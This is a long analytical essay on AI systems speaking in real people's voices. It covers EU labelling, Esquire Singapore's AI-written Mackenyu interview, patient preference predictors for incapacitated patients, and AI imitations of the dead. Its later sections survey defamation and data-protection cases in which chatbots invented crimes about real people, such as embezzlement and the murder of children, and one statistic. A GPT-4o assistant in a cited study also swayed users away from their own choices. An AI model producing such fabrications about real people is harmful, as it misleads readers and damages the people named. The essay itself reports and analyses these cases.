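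The same study offers the best evidence in favour of labels. In a follow-up with 300 people, the researchers found that telling participants the truth afterwards had worked, with no lasting measurable change to their beliefs or memories. But a debriefing gives a full explanation to someone who is paying attention, which an icon beside a headline does not. When the EU tested its icons on users in several countries, versions with a word such as "modified" were easier to notice and understand than those without. These results do not show that people who notice and understand a label then discount what they read.

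None of these experiments put a notice above a written interview with a real person, so any conclusion about the Schumacher case is an extrapolation. It is still reasonable to doubt that a label removes all influence. This matters most for the father with dementia. His children know that a machine wrote "I would like more company", but the sentence may still influence them when they choose the care home.

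### Screenshots and reposts

A label also has to stay with the content when people share only part of it. The code of practice handles this better for video than for text. Deployers should repeat the label at regular intervals in a deepfake video, where possible, because viewers may see only a clip or a screenshot. A published text needs the label only at the top or near the headline, so someone can photograph a later answer in an interview and post it without the label.

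Few of the people or platforms that pass an answer on have a duty to restore a missing label. The code only encourages deployers to work with platforms to preserve it, and the Commission does not treat a platform that only passes content on as a deployer. The Act does not cover private users who repost the answer. A watermark based on word choice survives a screenshot in principle, because the words stay the same, but one answer will often be too short for a detector to find the watermark.

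Little research seems to have measured how often labels disappear in this way, so the size of the problem is uncertain. An assistant can easily reduce it by printing "Invented answer" before each answer instead of the athlete's name, so that any screenshot of a whole answer includes the label. A user can still remove the label, but would have to do so on purpose.

### Esquire Singapore's disclosed interview

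In March 2026 Esquire Singapore published the kind of interview this view permits. The magazine had photographs of Mackenyu Arata, who plays Roronoa Zoro in Netflix's *One Piece*, but his schedule ruled out a meeting. The editors emailed him questions and got no answer in time, so they fed his earlier interviews into an AI programme and had it write new replies.

The magazine disclosed its use of AI in a note before the interview: "The following interview was produced with Claude, Copilot ..." (quoted in *AI ethics and the fake Mackenyu interview*). Esquire's piece appeared on 6 March and drew little attention at first, according to MustShareNews' *Esquire S'pore publishes AI-generated 'interview' with Japanese actor Mackenyu, sparks backlash online*. Readers later became angry, and some urged the actor to sue.

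Mackenyu's lack of consent was a central complaint. K-Comics Beat's *Fans enraged by Esquire Singapore’s AI Mackenyu Maeda interview* (2026) accepted that the magazine had fully disclosed what it did, but still called it wrong to generate answers for someone who never agreed. A critic at InPublishing compared the piece with emailed interviews in which the replies read as if a chatbot had written them. Unlike Mackenyu, the people in those interviews have at least approved the answers, which makes them a form of authorised ghostwriting.

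The same critic objected most to a passage, which the magazine later removed, in which the imitation talked about living up to the legacy of Mackenyu's dead father, the actor and martial artist Sonny Chiba. No careful reader would have believed that Mackenyu had said this to Esquire. The passage was offensive because strangers had written his feelings about his father and printed them under his name, and a larger notice would not have changed that.

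Defenders of labels can reply that much of the anger had nothing to do with Mackenyu. Marketing-Interactive reports that the media monitoring company CARMA found 83.3 per cent of the online reaction negative and 2.2 per cent positive, but linked the reaction to wider anxieties about AI in journalism and the creative industries. People who post about a scandal are also not a fair sample of readers. Some of them simply thought the article was lazy, which does not wrong the actor. The A.V. Club's *Esquire Singapore's One Piece "interview" mashes up AI slop and ghoulishness* mocked the introductory note for presenting a desperate measure as a bold philosophical experiment.

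That reply does not dispose of the passage about Chiba, and the magazine could simply have printed Mackenyu's real answers from the earlier interviews.

EU law does not treat a label as permission. The code of practice says that labelling does not exempt anyone from other laws, including requirements to obtain consent, and the Commission's guidelines also leave fundamental rights and data protection law in place. A German magazine could print the Esquire interview with the same notice, comply with Article 50 and still lose a lawsuit brought by the actor.

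## Who may speak for someone who has lost capacity

Consent, lawsuits, licences and labels do little for a father with advanced dementia, who cannot speak up for himself. Families, doctors and courts have long made decisions for people in his position, and have rules for doing so. Those rules let a son with the right authority decide about his father's operation, but it is much less clear that they let him write in the first person as his father.

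### How others decide for a patient

An adult can write an advance directive stating what treatment she would accept or refuse if she lost capacity. Most people never write one, and directives often fail to cover the situation that arises, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, a review of the arguments. In those cases, a surrogate, usually a close relative, has to decide.

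Surrogates can follow either of two standards. Under substituted judgment, they decide as the patient would have decided. Under the best-interests standard, they choose what is best for the patient. Suppose an operation could give a retired sailor several more good years, but he always said that nobody would ever cut him open. The operation may be in his best interests, but a surrogate following substituted judgment would have reason to refuse it. In less stark cases the standards often lead to the same decision, because a person's welfare depends partly on what he cares about.

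*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into the question of what the patient would have chosen and the moral claim that the surrogate ought to act on the answer. Software can help only with working out what the patient would have chosen.

German law puts the patient's own will first. A research paper from the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, quotes the Bundesgerichtshof's 2003 rule for dying patients who can no longer consent. Doctors must stop prolonging such a patient's life if he said earlier that he wanted them to stop, for instance in a directive. The judges derived the rule from human dignity, which is also the basis of the personality right. The doctors may ask what he would presumably have wanted only if nobody can establish what he said.

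Parliament put a similar order of priority into the Civil Code in 2009 with the *Gesetz ueber Patientenverfuegungen*, and dropped the requirement that the patient be dying. The rule is now section 1827. The Baden-Württemberg Ministry of Justice's *Patientenverfügung* explains that a directive must be in writing and its author must be an adult. If the directive fits the situation, the patient's court-appointed guardian has to carry it out. Otherwise the guardian has to establish the patient's treatment wishes or presumed will from concrete evidence, such as earlier remarks and religious beliefs. A leaflet from the Amtsgericht Blumenthal, a local court in Bremen, says guardians don't need a judge's approval even for life-or-death decisions if they and the doctors agree on what the patient would want.

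Section 1821 covers the rest of a person's affairs, including where she lives. The guardian must find out her wishes and follow them, including those she had before the guardianship, unless she clearly no longer holds them. He may depart from her wishes if following them would seriously endanger her or her property and her illness prevents her from recognising the danger, or if he cannot reasonably be expected to comply. When he departs from them because of such a danger, he must follow her presumed will, not his own idea of what is good for her.

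In the United States, state law governs these decisions. Under the Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act, a model law that several states have adopted, surrogates must follow the patient's instructions and other known wishes. If they don't know the patient's wishes, they must decide in the patient's best interests, taking the patient's values into account. In 1990 the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state may require clear and convincing evidence of a patient's wishes before letting a surrogate end tube feeding. The case concerned Nancy Cruzan, who was in a persistent vegetative state after a car crash. She had once told a housemate that she would not want to live unless she could live at least halfway normally, but Missouri's highest court considered this too unreliable to justify ending her feeding. Later in 1990, after more of her friends had testified, a judge let her parents stop it.

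### Deciding for someone and speaking as them

A guardian who refuses a ventilator for a patient acts under his own name. He tells the doctor, "She would not have wanted this", and the doctor can ask how he knows. If he instead hands over a letter he wrote in her style that reads "I do not want this", he disguises his own conclusion as her statement, even if his decision is right. The witnesses in Cruzan's case, by contrast, had to say what they had heard and when.

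Neither section 1821 nor section 1827 authorizes a guardian to write such a letter. Section 1827 comes closest, since it requires him to give the patient's will "expression and effect", but that refers to a directive she has already written. *Reconceptualizing the Experience of Surrogate Decision Making* (2009) distinguishes surrogates who report a patient's wishes from those who make a decision of their own. Both are legitimate, but the letter is wrong because it presents the guardian's own decision as a report of the patient's wishes.

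If a patient cannot accept or refuse a ventilator, someone else must decide for her, but there is rarely a need for anyone to speak about it in her voice. German law treats some acts as too personal for anyone else to perform, so a guardian cannot marry or make a will on her behalf. Giving a first-person account of how it feels to be ill seems closer to these acts than to those a guardian can perform, such as signing a lease.

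Guardians have clear authority to object to voicing. A guardian for an athlete in Schumacher's position could have sued Die Aktuelle. The guardian would find it much harder to justify selling an invented interview, because section 1821 binds him to the athlete's earlier wishes, and an athlete who kept saying "private is private" has made those wishes fairly clear. It is still fine for a wife to sign her husband's name on a birthday card, since the family knows who wrote it and nobody will treat it as evidence of his views.

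### The case for a model of the patient

The best argument for letting a machine speak for incapacitated people comes from medicine. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with S, a 26-year-old woman who suffers severe brain damage after a cardiac arrest. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on a feeding tube. She left no directive, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted.

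Annette Rid and David Wendler had earlier proposed a predictor that would use population surveys to look up what most people of S's age, sex and background want in such cases. Critics objected that this treats her as a typical member of a group, not as a person with her own reasons. Earp and his co-authors would instead take an existing language model and fine-tune it, or train it further, on a smaller set of texts in S's own words. These could include emails, blog posts, transcripts of conversations with her doctors and answers to questionnaires about treatment. Developers could give the medically relevant texts more weight by training the model on them more often.

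The result would be a "digital psychological twin" that her family and doctors could question. It might predict that S would want to continue the tube feeding, even if most women like her would not. It would also try to predict how much say she would want her family to have, and how certain she would be. Nobody has yet built and tested the full system. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) report in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that some of them are working on a prototype.

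Such a model could help patients who have no relatives and ease the distress of relatives who feel solely responsible for a death. It might also keep the patient's views separate from the family's. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites research in which 78 per cent of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on her preferences. According to *Free-Text Responses in a Nationally Representative Experimental Survey about End-of-Life Care Choices*, people choosing care for someone with dementia draw partly on their own experiences and religious beliefs. A defender of voicing could add that a daughter who hears her mother's turns of phrase may remember what her mother cared about and stop thinking about what she herself would choose.

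### How well relatives and machines predict

Relatives are a weaker benchmark than one might expect. Researchers cannot ask unconscious patients what they want, so they use hypothetical cases. They ask a patient whether she would want, for example, to stay on a breathing machine after a stroke that left her in a coma, and separately ask her surrogate to predict her answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes this method and notes that more than 90 per cent of the scenarios involved life-saving or life-sustaining treatment.

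Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, pooled 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates predicted patients' treatment preferences correctly 68 per cent of the time, while a coin toss would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen themselves did no better, nor did those who had discussed treatment with them beforehand. Discussion may still help, since *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, includes a study in which surrogates predicted better after listening to the patient talk about her values.

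Three recent tests used software in place of a surrogate. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025) used a survey of older Swiss people to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. Its statistical models, which were not language models, predicted this better than the respondents' partners did.

In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4 examples of a patient's choices between pairs of cancer treatments and asked it to predict further choices. The patients were synthetic, built from the answers of real people with a history of cancer.

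In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) asked 15 adults in Singapore to train an assistant based on GPT-4o to make resuscitation decisions for them. The participants entered what mattered to them, then made their own choice in each of five scenarios before seeing the assistant's. They ended up agreeing with it in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7 per cent. But in nine of those cases they had first chosen the opposite and changed their minds after reading its reasons. The assistant therefore predicted their original choice in only 56 cases, about 75 per cent.

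| Study | Who predicted | Whose choices | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shalowitz and colleagues | Relatives and chosen surrogates | Patients in 16 studies | 68% |
| *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* | Surrogates | People imagining dementia or similar conditions | 71% (median) |
| Starke, Schopp and colleagues | Statistical models | 1,811 people in Switzerland | Up to 70.6% |
| Cheng and colleagues | GPT-4 | 50 synthetic cancer patients | 70.5% |
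| Sim and colleagues | GPT-4o | 15 adults in Singapore | 75%, before they saw its answer |

The tasks differ too much to rank software against relatives, but the software seems to do about as well when it has good information. Without good information, it does much worse. With only five sample choices from a patient, GPT-4 was right 53 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models, and newer ones may do better. None of these studies tested a model fine-tuned on a patient's private writings, which is what Earp and his co-authors propose.

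Earp and colleagues (2026) cite a more encouraging experiment with 1,052 people. Researchers gave language models the transcript of a long interview with each person and had the models answer a social survey as that person. The models matched the participants' answers about 85 per cent as well as the participants matched their own answers when asked again two weeks later. In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) replies that reading an interview is a different task from learning from years of emails through fine-tuning, and that the result is little evidence of how the proposed predictor would perform.

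Average accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes a system makes. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) argues that wrongly predicting that a patient would refuse resuscitation is worse than the opposite error, because nobody can undo it. A predictor that is right slightly more often than the patient's daughter could still be more dangerous if it makes this error more often.

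### Is a prediction the patient's own choice?

Many critics would object even to a perfectly accurate predictor. Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, argue that respecting someone's autonomy means understanding her reasons, and that only another autonomous person can fully do this. (Both later helped to build the Swiss model.) An abstract from a conference of the Australasian Association of Bioethics and Health Law (2025) similarly argues that autonomy matters both because it gets people what they prefer and because it lets them decide which of their preferences they identify with. A model can extrapolate from S's past emails, but S might have reconsidered her views when she faced the real decision.

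Earp and colleagues answer that this objection would rule out many human surrogates. If a grandfather has told his family that he wants no treatment in a hopeless coma, they should respect that even if they never understood why. This is a good reply for medical decisions, but it does not support voicing, because the family reports the grandfather's choice and does not claim to be making it as him. A model that writes "I refuse treatment" in his voice presents a prediction of what he would choose as a choice he has made.

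In 2026 Earp and colleagues accepted that the predictor should find the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, even if he would have picked a different one. Their example is a man so afraid of needles that he would have refused drugs he needed. Giving him the drugs may well be right, but a model speaking as him would then have to say "I accept the injection", which he would not have said.

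### When a guess sounds like testimony

First-person wording also affects its readers. Starke and Jox warn that a fine-tuned model might reproduce the views most common in its original training data while using the patient's favourite phrases. Her family would trust the content because they recognised the phrases.

Marchegiani would use AI to search the patient's writings and show the family the passages for and against a treatment, word for word, instead of fine-tuning a model to answer in her style. If the writings contain a relevant remark, Marchegiani argues, the family can read it with its date and context, whereas a fine-tuned model cannot distinguish a considered statement from a joke made twenty years ago. If they contain nothing relevant, the model will still produce a fluent answer.

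The Singapore study suggests that the worry about persuasion is realistic. The assistant contradicted its users' own choices 19 times, and in nine of these cases they changed their minds to agree with it. Sim and colleagues suggest that its reasoning helped users reflect, and some may have had good grounds to reconsider. But these users knew what they wanted and had just written it down, and the assistant did not imitate them. A tired son who is unsure what his mother wanted and reads the answer in her voice will probably be easier to sway.

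Earp and his co-authors want a predictor to state how confident it is, and they want families and doctors to treat its output as one piece of evidence. Their example of a reason it might offer cites a 1990 email in which John told Jack he was sad that Jack's father could not communicate after a stroke, and that he himself would never want to be kept alive like that. The example is written in the third person and would work just as well in a medical file, which suggests that the predictor can do its job without speaking as the patient.

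Patients often never wrote about the decision at hand, so a search tool cannot do everything the predictor is supposed to do. Relatives then infer an answer from the patient's general values, and a model could reasonably help with that. It can write in the third person, as in "She would probably refuse, because she valued her independence", since the first person would make the answer more moving without adding any evidence for it.

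Families may also feel that they have to follow a predictor's answer. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that an accurate predictor could oblige relatives and doctors to follow it, even where they believe something else would be better for the patient. Earp and his co-authors would let families decline to use one. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of predictors, but a major theme was that surrogates should decide how to use them. Some surrogates worried that hospitals might use predictions to deny expensive care.

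### Voices arranged in advance

Patients with motor neurone disease can record their voice before they lose it, so that a computer can later speak in it. Peter Scott-Morgan, a British roboticist with the disease, did this before he lost his voice in an operation in 2019. In 2024, U.S. Representative Jennifer Wexton addressed the House in an AI voice built from recordings of her earlier speeches, after a degenerative brain disease had damaged her own voice. Both still chose their own words, whereas in the care-home request an AI would generate the father's.

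Scott-Morgan was also willing to let software suggest replies, giving up some control to make conversation faster. This is a form of ghostwriting as long as the user can reject a suggestion. If the user loses the capacity to judge the suggestions and the software keeps generating replies, it is voicing the user.

A person could agree beforehand to let an AI speak as them after they lose capacity. Under section 1821, earlier wishes bind a guardian, so a grandmother could write that a model trained on her letters may answer her grandchildren's questions about her childhood. She should say who may use it and for what, because permission to tell family stories does not cover advising on her medical care. Recording her voice for her own use does not imply either permission. If the imitation later upsets her, her guardian should take that as a sign that she no longer wants it.

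Earp and colleagues mention a proposal that avoids most of these difficulties. The model would draft an advance directive while the person can still read, correct and approve it. By approving the draft, she makes the words her own, as a minister does with a speechwriter's text.

### Children

Substituted judgment does not work for a toddler, who has never had settled values to reconstruct. Parents therefore decide mainly by the child's interests. Their authority covers a birthday poem in the toddler's name, but it should not let a mother produce a statement for a custody hearing in her seven-year-old daughter's name, saying that the girl wants to live with her. The mother would be inventing evidence in her own favour, and the girl can speak for herself.

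### Two imitations of the dead

The dead can no longer suffer from what others say in their name, and the law protects them less than the living. Two recent cases are still useful for comparison because the family spoke for the dead person in one and a stranger did in the other.

In 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed another driver, Christopher Pelkey, in a road-rage incident in Arizona. At the sentencing in May 2025, Pelkey's family played a video of an AI imitation of him. The imitation first explained that AI had created it, then told Horcasitas that it believed in forgiveness and that in another life the two men might have been friends. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, had written the words. Judge Todd Lang praised the video, said he heard the forgiveness in it, and imposed ten and a half years for manslaughter, a year more than the prosecution had requested.

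Much of what Wales did is defensible. Arizona lets the families of homicide victims speak at sentencing, and nobody in court thought that Pelkey was talking. She also took substituted judgment seriously, since she had Pelkey forgive Horcasitas although she was not ready to forgive him herself and asked for the maximum sentence. But the judge's response suggests that he took the forgiveness partly as Pelkey's own. If Wales had said "My brother would have forgiven you" in her own voice, the court would have received the same information, and it would have been clear that it came from her. A less scrupulous author could use the same technique to make a victim appear to demand the maximum sentence.

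Jennifer Crecente was 18 when her former boyfriend murdered her in Texas in 2006. In October 2024 her father, Drew Crecente, received an automatic alert about her name and found that someone had used her name and yearbook photograph for a chatbot on Character.AI. The bot's profile described her as a writer on video games, apparently because her uncle is one. Character.AI removed the bot after the family complained, and said it had broken the company's impersonation rules.

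Whoever made this bot had no connection with the family and no apparent interest in what she was really like. Her father's permission would have removed most of the wrong, because he was the person the bot hurt. A relative's permission justifies much less when the patient is alive, because the patient still has interests of his own and may need protection from that relative's influence.

### Answering the question about the care home

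Suppose the son now asks an assistant to answer as his father: does he want to move to a care home?

The son may not have authority to decide this. In Germany an adult child has no automatic power to act for a parent and needs either a power of attorney or a court appointment. Even a guardian may give up the father's home only in line with the father's wishes or presumed will, and needs the court's approval to end the tenancy. An assistant can mention that the son may need legal authority, but it does not have to investigate whether he has it.

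The father may also still have wishes. People with advanced dementia often show whether they feel safe in a place or enjoy company, even if they cannot weigh up a move. The assistant should ask how he reacts at home and on visits elsewhere, and whether anyone has asked him in simple words what he wants. If the assistant answers in his place, his children may feel that they have already consulted him.

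The assistant can also ask what the father said about care homes, when, and to whom. If he made a remark at 60, after visiting his own mother in a bad home, he may have been talking more about that home than about homes in general. The assistant could then write: "In 2019 he told your sister that he wanted to stay near his garden. You describe him as sociable, which could be a reason for the move, but nobody has mentioned him saying so." It should also point out what is missing and suggest asking his old friends. Given how poorly GPT-4 did with five sample choices, three sentences from one son are far too little for a confident prediction, however good the model.

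The assistant can accept some requests to play the father. If the family has decided on the move and the son dreads telling his father, he may want to practise. The assistant could play the father as frightened or angry, or repeat the same question, which could help the son find gentler words. The son would be preparing to talk to his father, who can still answer differently from the imitation.

The son could misuse even a careful answer to his original question, for instance by showing his sister only the half that supports him. But she would see that the answer was based on what he told the assistant, and she could add what she remembers. If the assistant answered as her father, she would seem to be arguing with him.

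## Who answers for the words: the user, the publisher or the AI company

A magazine interview invented by an AI assistant involves a user who requested it, an AI company whose model wrote it, and a publisher that printed it. If only the publisher is legally responsible, an assistant can write almost anything in a private chat and leave the user to answer for what happens next. If showing the text to the user already wrongs the person being imitated, the company has to be much stricter.

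### When showing someone a text counts as publication

In defamation law, publication means communicating a statement to at least one person other than the person it is about. An email to a single colleague is enough. Taken literally, this definition means that a chatbot's answer about somebody else is published as soon as the user sees it.

OpenAI disputed this in Walters v. OpenAI, an early American libel suit over a chatbot. OpenAI (2023) asked the Georgia court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is a drafting tool that, like a spellchecker, does not "publish" text. Under OpenAI's terms, users own the output and are responsible for anything they publish, so on this argument the text had reached only the user, who counted as its author. OpenAI also cited a federal appeals ruling that a software program's makers had not defamed bar applicants when the program wrongly reported to Georgia's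 bar that they had failed their exam.

The Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, never answered the argument. Its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* gives no reasons, and OpenAI later won on other grounds.

Comparing a chatbot to a spellchecker works poorly when a user asks a question and the chatbot accuses someone of a made-up crime, because the user neither wrote the accusation nor wanted it. The comparison works better when the user asks for a made-up confession by a minister, because the user has chosen the speaker and the subject and knows that the minister said none of it.

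### Walters: warnings and a reader who did not believe

Fred Riehl, who edits a news and advocacy website, asked ChatGPT in May 2023 to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT replied that it could not open the link and that its knowledge ended in September 2021, before the lawsuit began. Riehl kept trying, and ChatGPT eventually told him, falsely, that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl sat on the foundation's board and knew Walters, and within 90 minutes he established that ChatGPT had made up the accusation. When both men tried the same request the next day, ChatGPT described a different lawsuit with different parties.

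Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, without a trial. She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, because Riehl had seen repeated warnings and knew from experience that ChatGPT invents things. Riehl had not believed the answer either, which was enough to defeat the claim under Georgia law. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes her reasoning at length.

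Walters also failed to show that OpenAI was at fault. He argued that it was negligent to release a program known to make things up, but Cason replied that such a rule would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove actual malice, which was even harder. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to reduce errors were "industry-leading", and Walters offered nothing to rebut this. He also admitted he had suffered no damage. The think tank AEI thought the ruling would encourage other AI companies to make similar efforts, since OpenAI's had helped it win.

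Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) reports that, before the ruling, Walters compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but …". The comparison is fair because a gossip cannot escape liability by sounding unsure. Goldman observes that if general warnings are enough, suits of this kind are pointless. But ChatGPT had also told Riehl that it could not read this particular document, which is much stronger evidence that a user was wary than a line of small print under the text box.

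### Starbuck and Wolf River: complaints the company had received

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely linked him to the riot at the U.S. Capitol on 6 January 2021. Meta settled that August and took him on as an adviser on political bias in AI, so no court ruled on the claim.

In October 2025 Starbuck sued Google in Delaware over 22 answers from its AI tools. The answers falsely stated, among other things, that several women had accused him of sexual assault and that he had shot a man in the leg. Google replied that Starbuck had deliberately misused the tools to produce the answers and could not name anyone they had misled, according to Brittain (2025), in *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*.

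In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case. At this stage, Delaware requires only that success be possible. Google accepted, for the purposes of its motion, that AI output can be defamatory, so the judge did not have to decide whether it can.

To show publication, Starbuck relied on a statement by Google's AI that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google pointed out that he was asking the court to trust a chatbot he accused of constant lying. Adams replied that the figure might still be right. It seems more likely to be another invention, since chatbots don't normally have access to records of other people's conversations. Starbuck also described two people who had approached him after reading false claims about him, and they will be more useful to him at trial if he can find them.

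The judge differed from the Georgia court on two points that had helped OpenAI. Delaware law requires proof only that a reader would understand the statement as defamatory, not that any reader believed it. Google could not yet rely on its warnings, because the court had no evidence of which warnings users had seen.

Starbuck's best argument is that Google had been warned. He had complained publicly since December 2023, and he wrote to the company on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before the first of the 22 answers. A public figure has to show that the responsible people at a company acted with actual malice. Adams held that this could be shown if they had learned of the falsehoods from the letters and done nothing. Walters had no such evidence. By the same reasoning, if Renate Künast told an AI company that the quotation about learning Turkish was false and its assistant kept presenting it as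 hers, the company could no longer say it didn't know.

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has clearer evidence of harm. It sued Google in March 2025 because Google's AI falsely said that the state's attorney general had sued the company. Former customers said they had cancelled contracts after finding the claim through Google, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. Those customers believed what they read and acted on it, which nobody did in Walters's case. No ruling on the merits seems to have been published by early December 2026.

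### Hamburg and Munich: the company's own statement

German courts have been quicker to hold the AI company responsible. In August 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replied to a user on X with a list of organisations that supposedly depended on state funding. The list included Campact, a campaign group that says it takes no government money. The exchange was publicly accessible, as Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* notes, so it didn't matter whether showing an answer to one user counts as publication.

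The Hamburg Regional Court (LG Hamburg, 2025) issued a preliminary injunction against xAI the following month. xAI had offered no evidence that the claim was true. The judges held that it made no difference that a machine had written the post. They reasoned that X users would not discount it for that reason, and might even trust it more, because Grok described its answers as based on facts. They also held that xAI had adopted the answers as its own by presenting them on an account it ran.

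A Munich court extended this reasoning to answers that appear only when someone searches for them. Two related publishers had complained about Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results. Google's autocomplete had suggested searching for the publishers' online shop together with the German word for "scam". The summary for that search began with "Yes" and described subscription traps. It also linked the publishers to a dubious firm they had nothing to do with, although none of the pages Google cited made that connection.

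LG München I (2026) held that the summary was Google's own statement because it contained conclusions of its own and claims that appeared in none of the sources. Google objected that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges answered that a false statement is still false even if further research would expose it, and compared the users to people who read only a newspaper's front page. They added that the publishers would otherwise have nobody to sue for the invented claims. Connor reported for DW that the ruling was not final and that Google said it would appeal.

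Much of the difference from Georgia comes from the rules on fault. Walters had to prove that OpenAI was careless or worse, whereas a German court can order a company to stop repeating a falsehood even if nobody was at fault. An injunction also costs the company much less than American damages might, so judges have less reason to hesitate before granting one.

A business that puts a chatbot on its own website can be responsible too. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the appeal court in Hamm ruled against a cosmetic surgery clinic whose chatbot had given the clinic's two managing directors specialist titles they did not hold. That ruling was not final either, but it suggests that a company whose website lets visitors chat with an imitation of its founder would be responsible for what the imitation tells them.

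### Errors and requested inventions

In all these cases the users, according to the claimants, wanted true information, and the model produced something false unprompted. A person who asks an assistant to speak as somebody else usually wants invented words. He cannot be misled about whether the senator said them, so the rulings against xAI and Google do not show that the assistant wronged the senator by writing them.

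Under the Georgia test, words that a user asked the AI to invent do not count as defamation, because their only reader does not believe them. Delaware's test would probably lead to the same result, since no reasonable reader would take a quotation he had just requested as fact. The Munich court's worry about victims with nobody to sue is also weaker here, because the person imitated can sue the user who publishes the text, though this helps less if the user posts it anonymously.

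A role-play can still contain errors that the user did not ask for. Suppose a tenant names his landlord and asks an assistant to play him so that he can rehearse a dispute, and the "landlord" mentions a conviction for fraud. The tenant knows that the conversation is invented but may think that the assistant found the conviction online. The assistant has then made a factual claim about a real man in the form of fiction. The risk is greatest with famous people, since users know that models are trained on a lot of text about them. An assistant that plays Michael Schumacher and describes his present condition may lead a fan to believe that the description is based on real information.

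Providers can reduce this risk without refusing the role-play. The assistant can keep to facts the user supplied or that it can source, and avoid inventing crimes, illnesses and affairs. If the user asks whether a detail is true, the assistant should drop the character and answer.

Applied to requests for voicing, the rulings suggest roughly this division of responsibility:

| What happens | Who most likely answers for it |
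|---|---|
| A user rehearses with an imitation of his boss and keeps it to himself | Nobody |
| A user orders a fake interview and publishes it as real | The user, and any publisher who knew |
| A chatbot replies publicly on X in a politician's voice, and readers take it as a real quotation | The company that runs the account, at least in Germany |
| A role-play includes an invented crime that the user believes | The AI company, if the claimant can prove any fault the law requires |
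| A shop's chatbot gives false advice in its founder's name | The shop |

A public reply on X in a politician's voice is riskier than a private role-play, even if the user's request is identical, because other people may see a screenshot of the reply without the request that prompted it. An assistant that posts publicly therefore has to meet a publisher's standard, whereas one in a private chat can rely on the user knowing what they asked for.

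### Does Section 230 cover generated text?

Section 230, the federal law behind the ruling against California's AB 2655, protects online services from liability only for information that someone else provided. If a user posts a fake confession on Facebook, the person defamed can sue the user but generally not Meta.

Section 230 defines the provider of information as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. A company whose model composes a sentence seems to fit that definition. Law professors Volokh and Bambauer take the view in *Can AI Libel You?* that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, though not in a ruling, when he remarked that AI that generates poetry or polemics goes beyond selecting other people's content.

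The companies have not relied much on Section 230 either. OpenAI did not raise it when it asked the Georgia court to dismiss Walters's suit, nor did Google in its motion against Starbuck. They may have expected the argument to fail, or wanted to avoid setting a precedent.

A company would have a better argument for immunity when the user supplies the falsehood. If a user types that a minister took a bribe from a builder and asks the assistant to put this in the first person, the damaging claim is the user's, and the model has changed only its form. The company could then compare itself to a word processor. If the user asks only for "a shocking confession" and the model generates the bribe, the model has created the part that makes the text defamatory. Many requests fall between these examples, and a company would be unwise to count on immunity for them.

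Section 230 also protects individual users. In 2006 California's Supreme Court held that a woman who had reposted someone else's article online was immune, even though she had chosen to share it. People who spread a fake interview made by a stranger can therefore often escape the liability a printed magazine would face for running it. The person imitated then has to find whoever first posted it.

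EU law gives hosts similar protection from liability, but the Munich court refused to apply it to AI Overviews because Google was doing more than storing what others had written.

### The right to accurate data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people another legal remedy. It requires whoever decides why and how to process personal data, called the controller, to keep the data accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors. People can demand that the controller correct their data and, in many situations, erase it. They do not have to show that a statement damaged their reputation, and they can complain to a data protection authority without paying a lawyer. The regulation protects only living people, so the Munich publishers could not use it.

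The Austrian privacy group noyb tested these duties in April 2024, when it complained on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said that it could not correct the date, and that it could block answers about him only by blocking other information about him as well.

A second complaint, in March 2025, concerned a much worse error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, had asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and gone to prison for 21 years. This was false, but the answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town, so a neighbour could easily have believed it. OpenAI had since connected ChatGPT to web search, and the chatbot no longer repeated the story. noyb argued that the false data might still be in the model and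 that a warning about possible mistakes does not remove the duty of accuracy.

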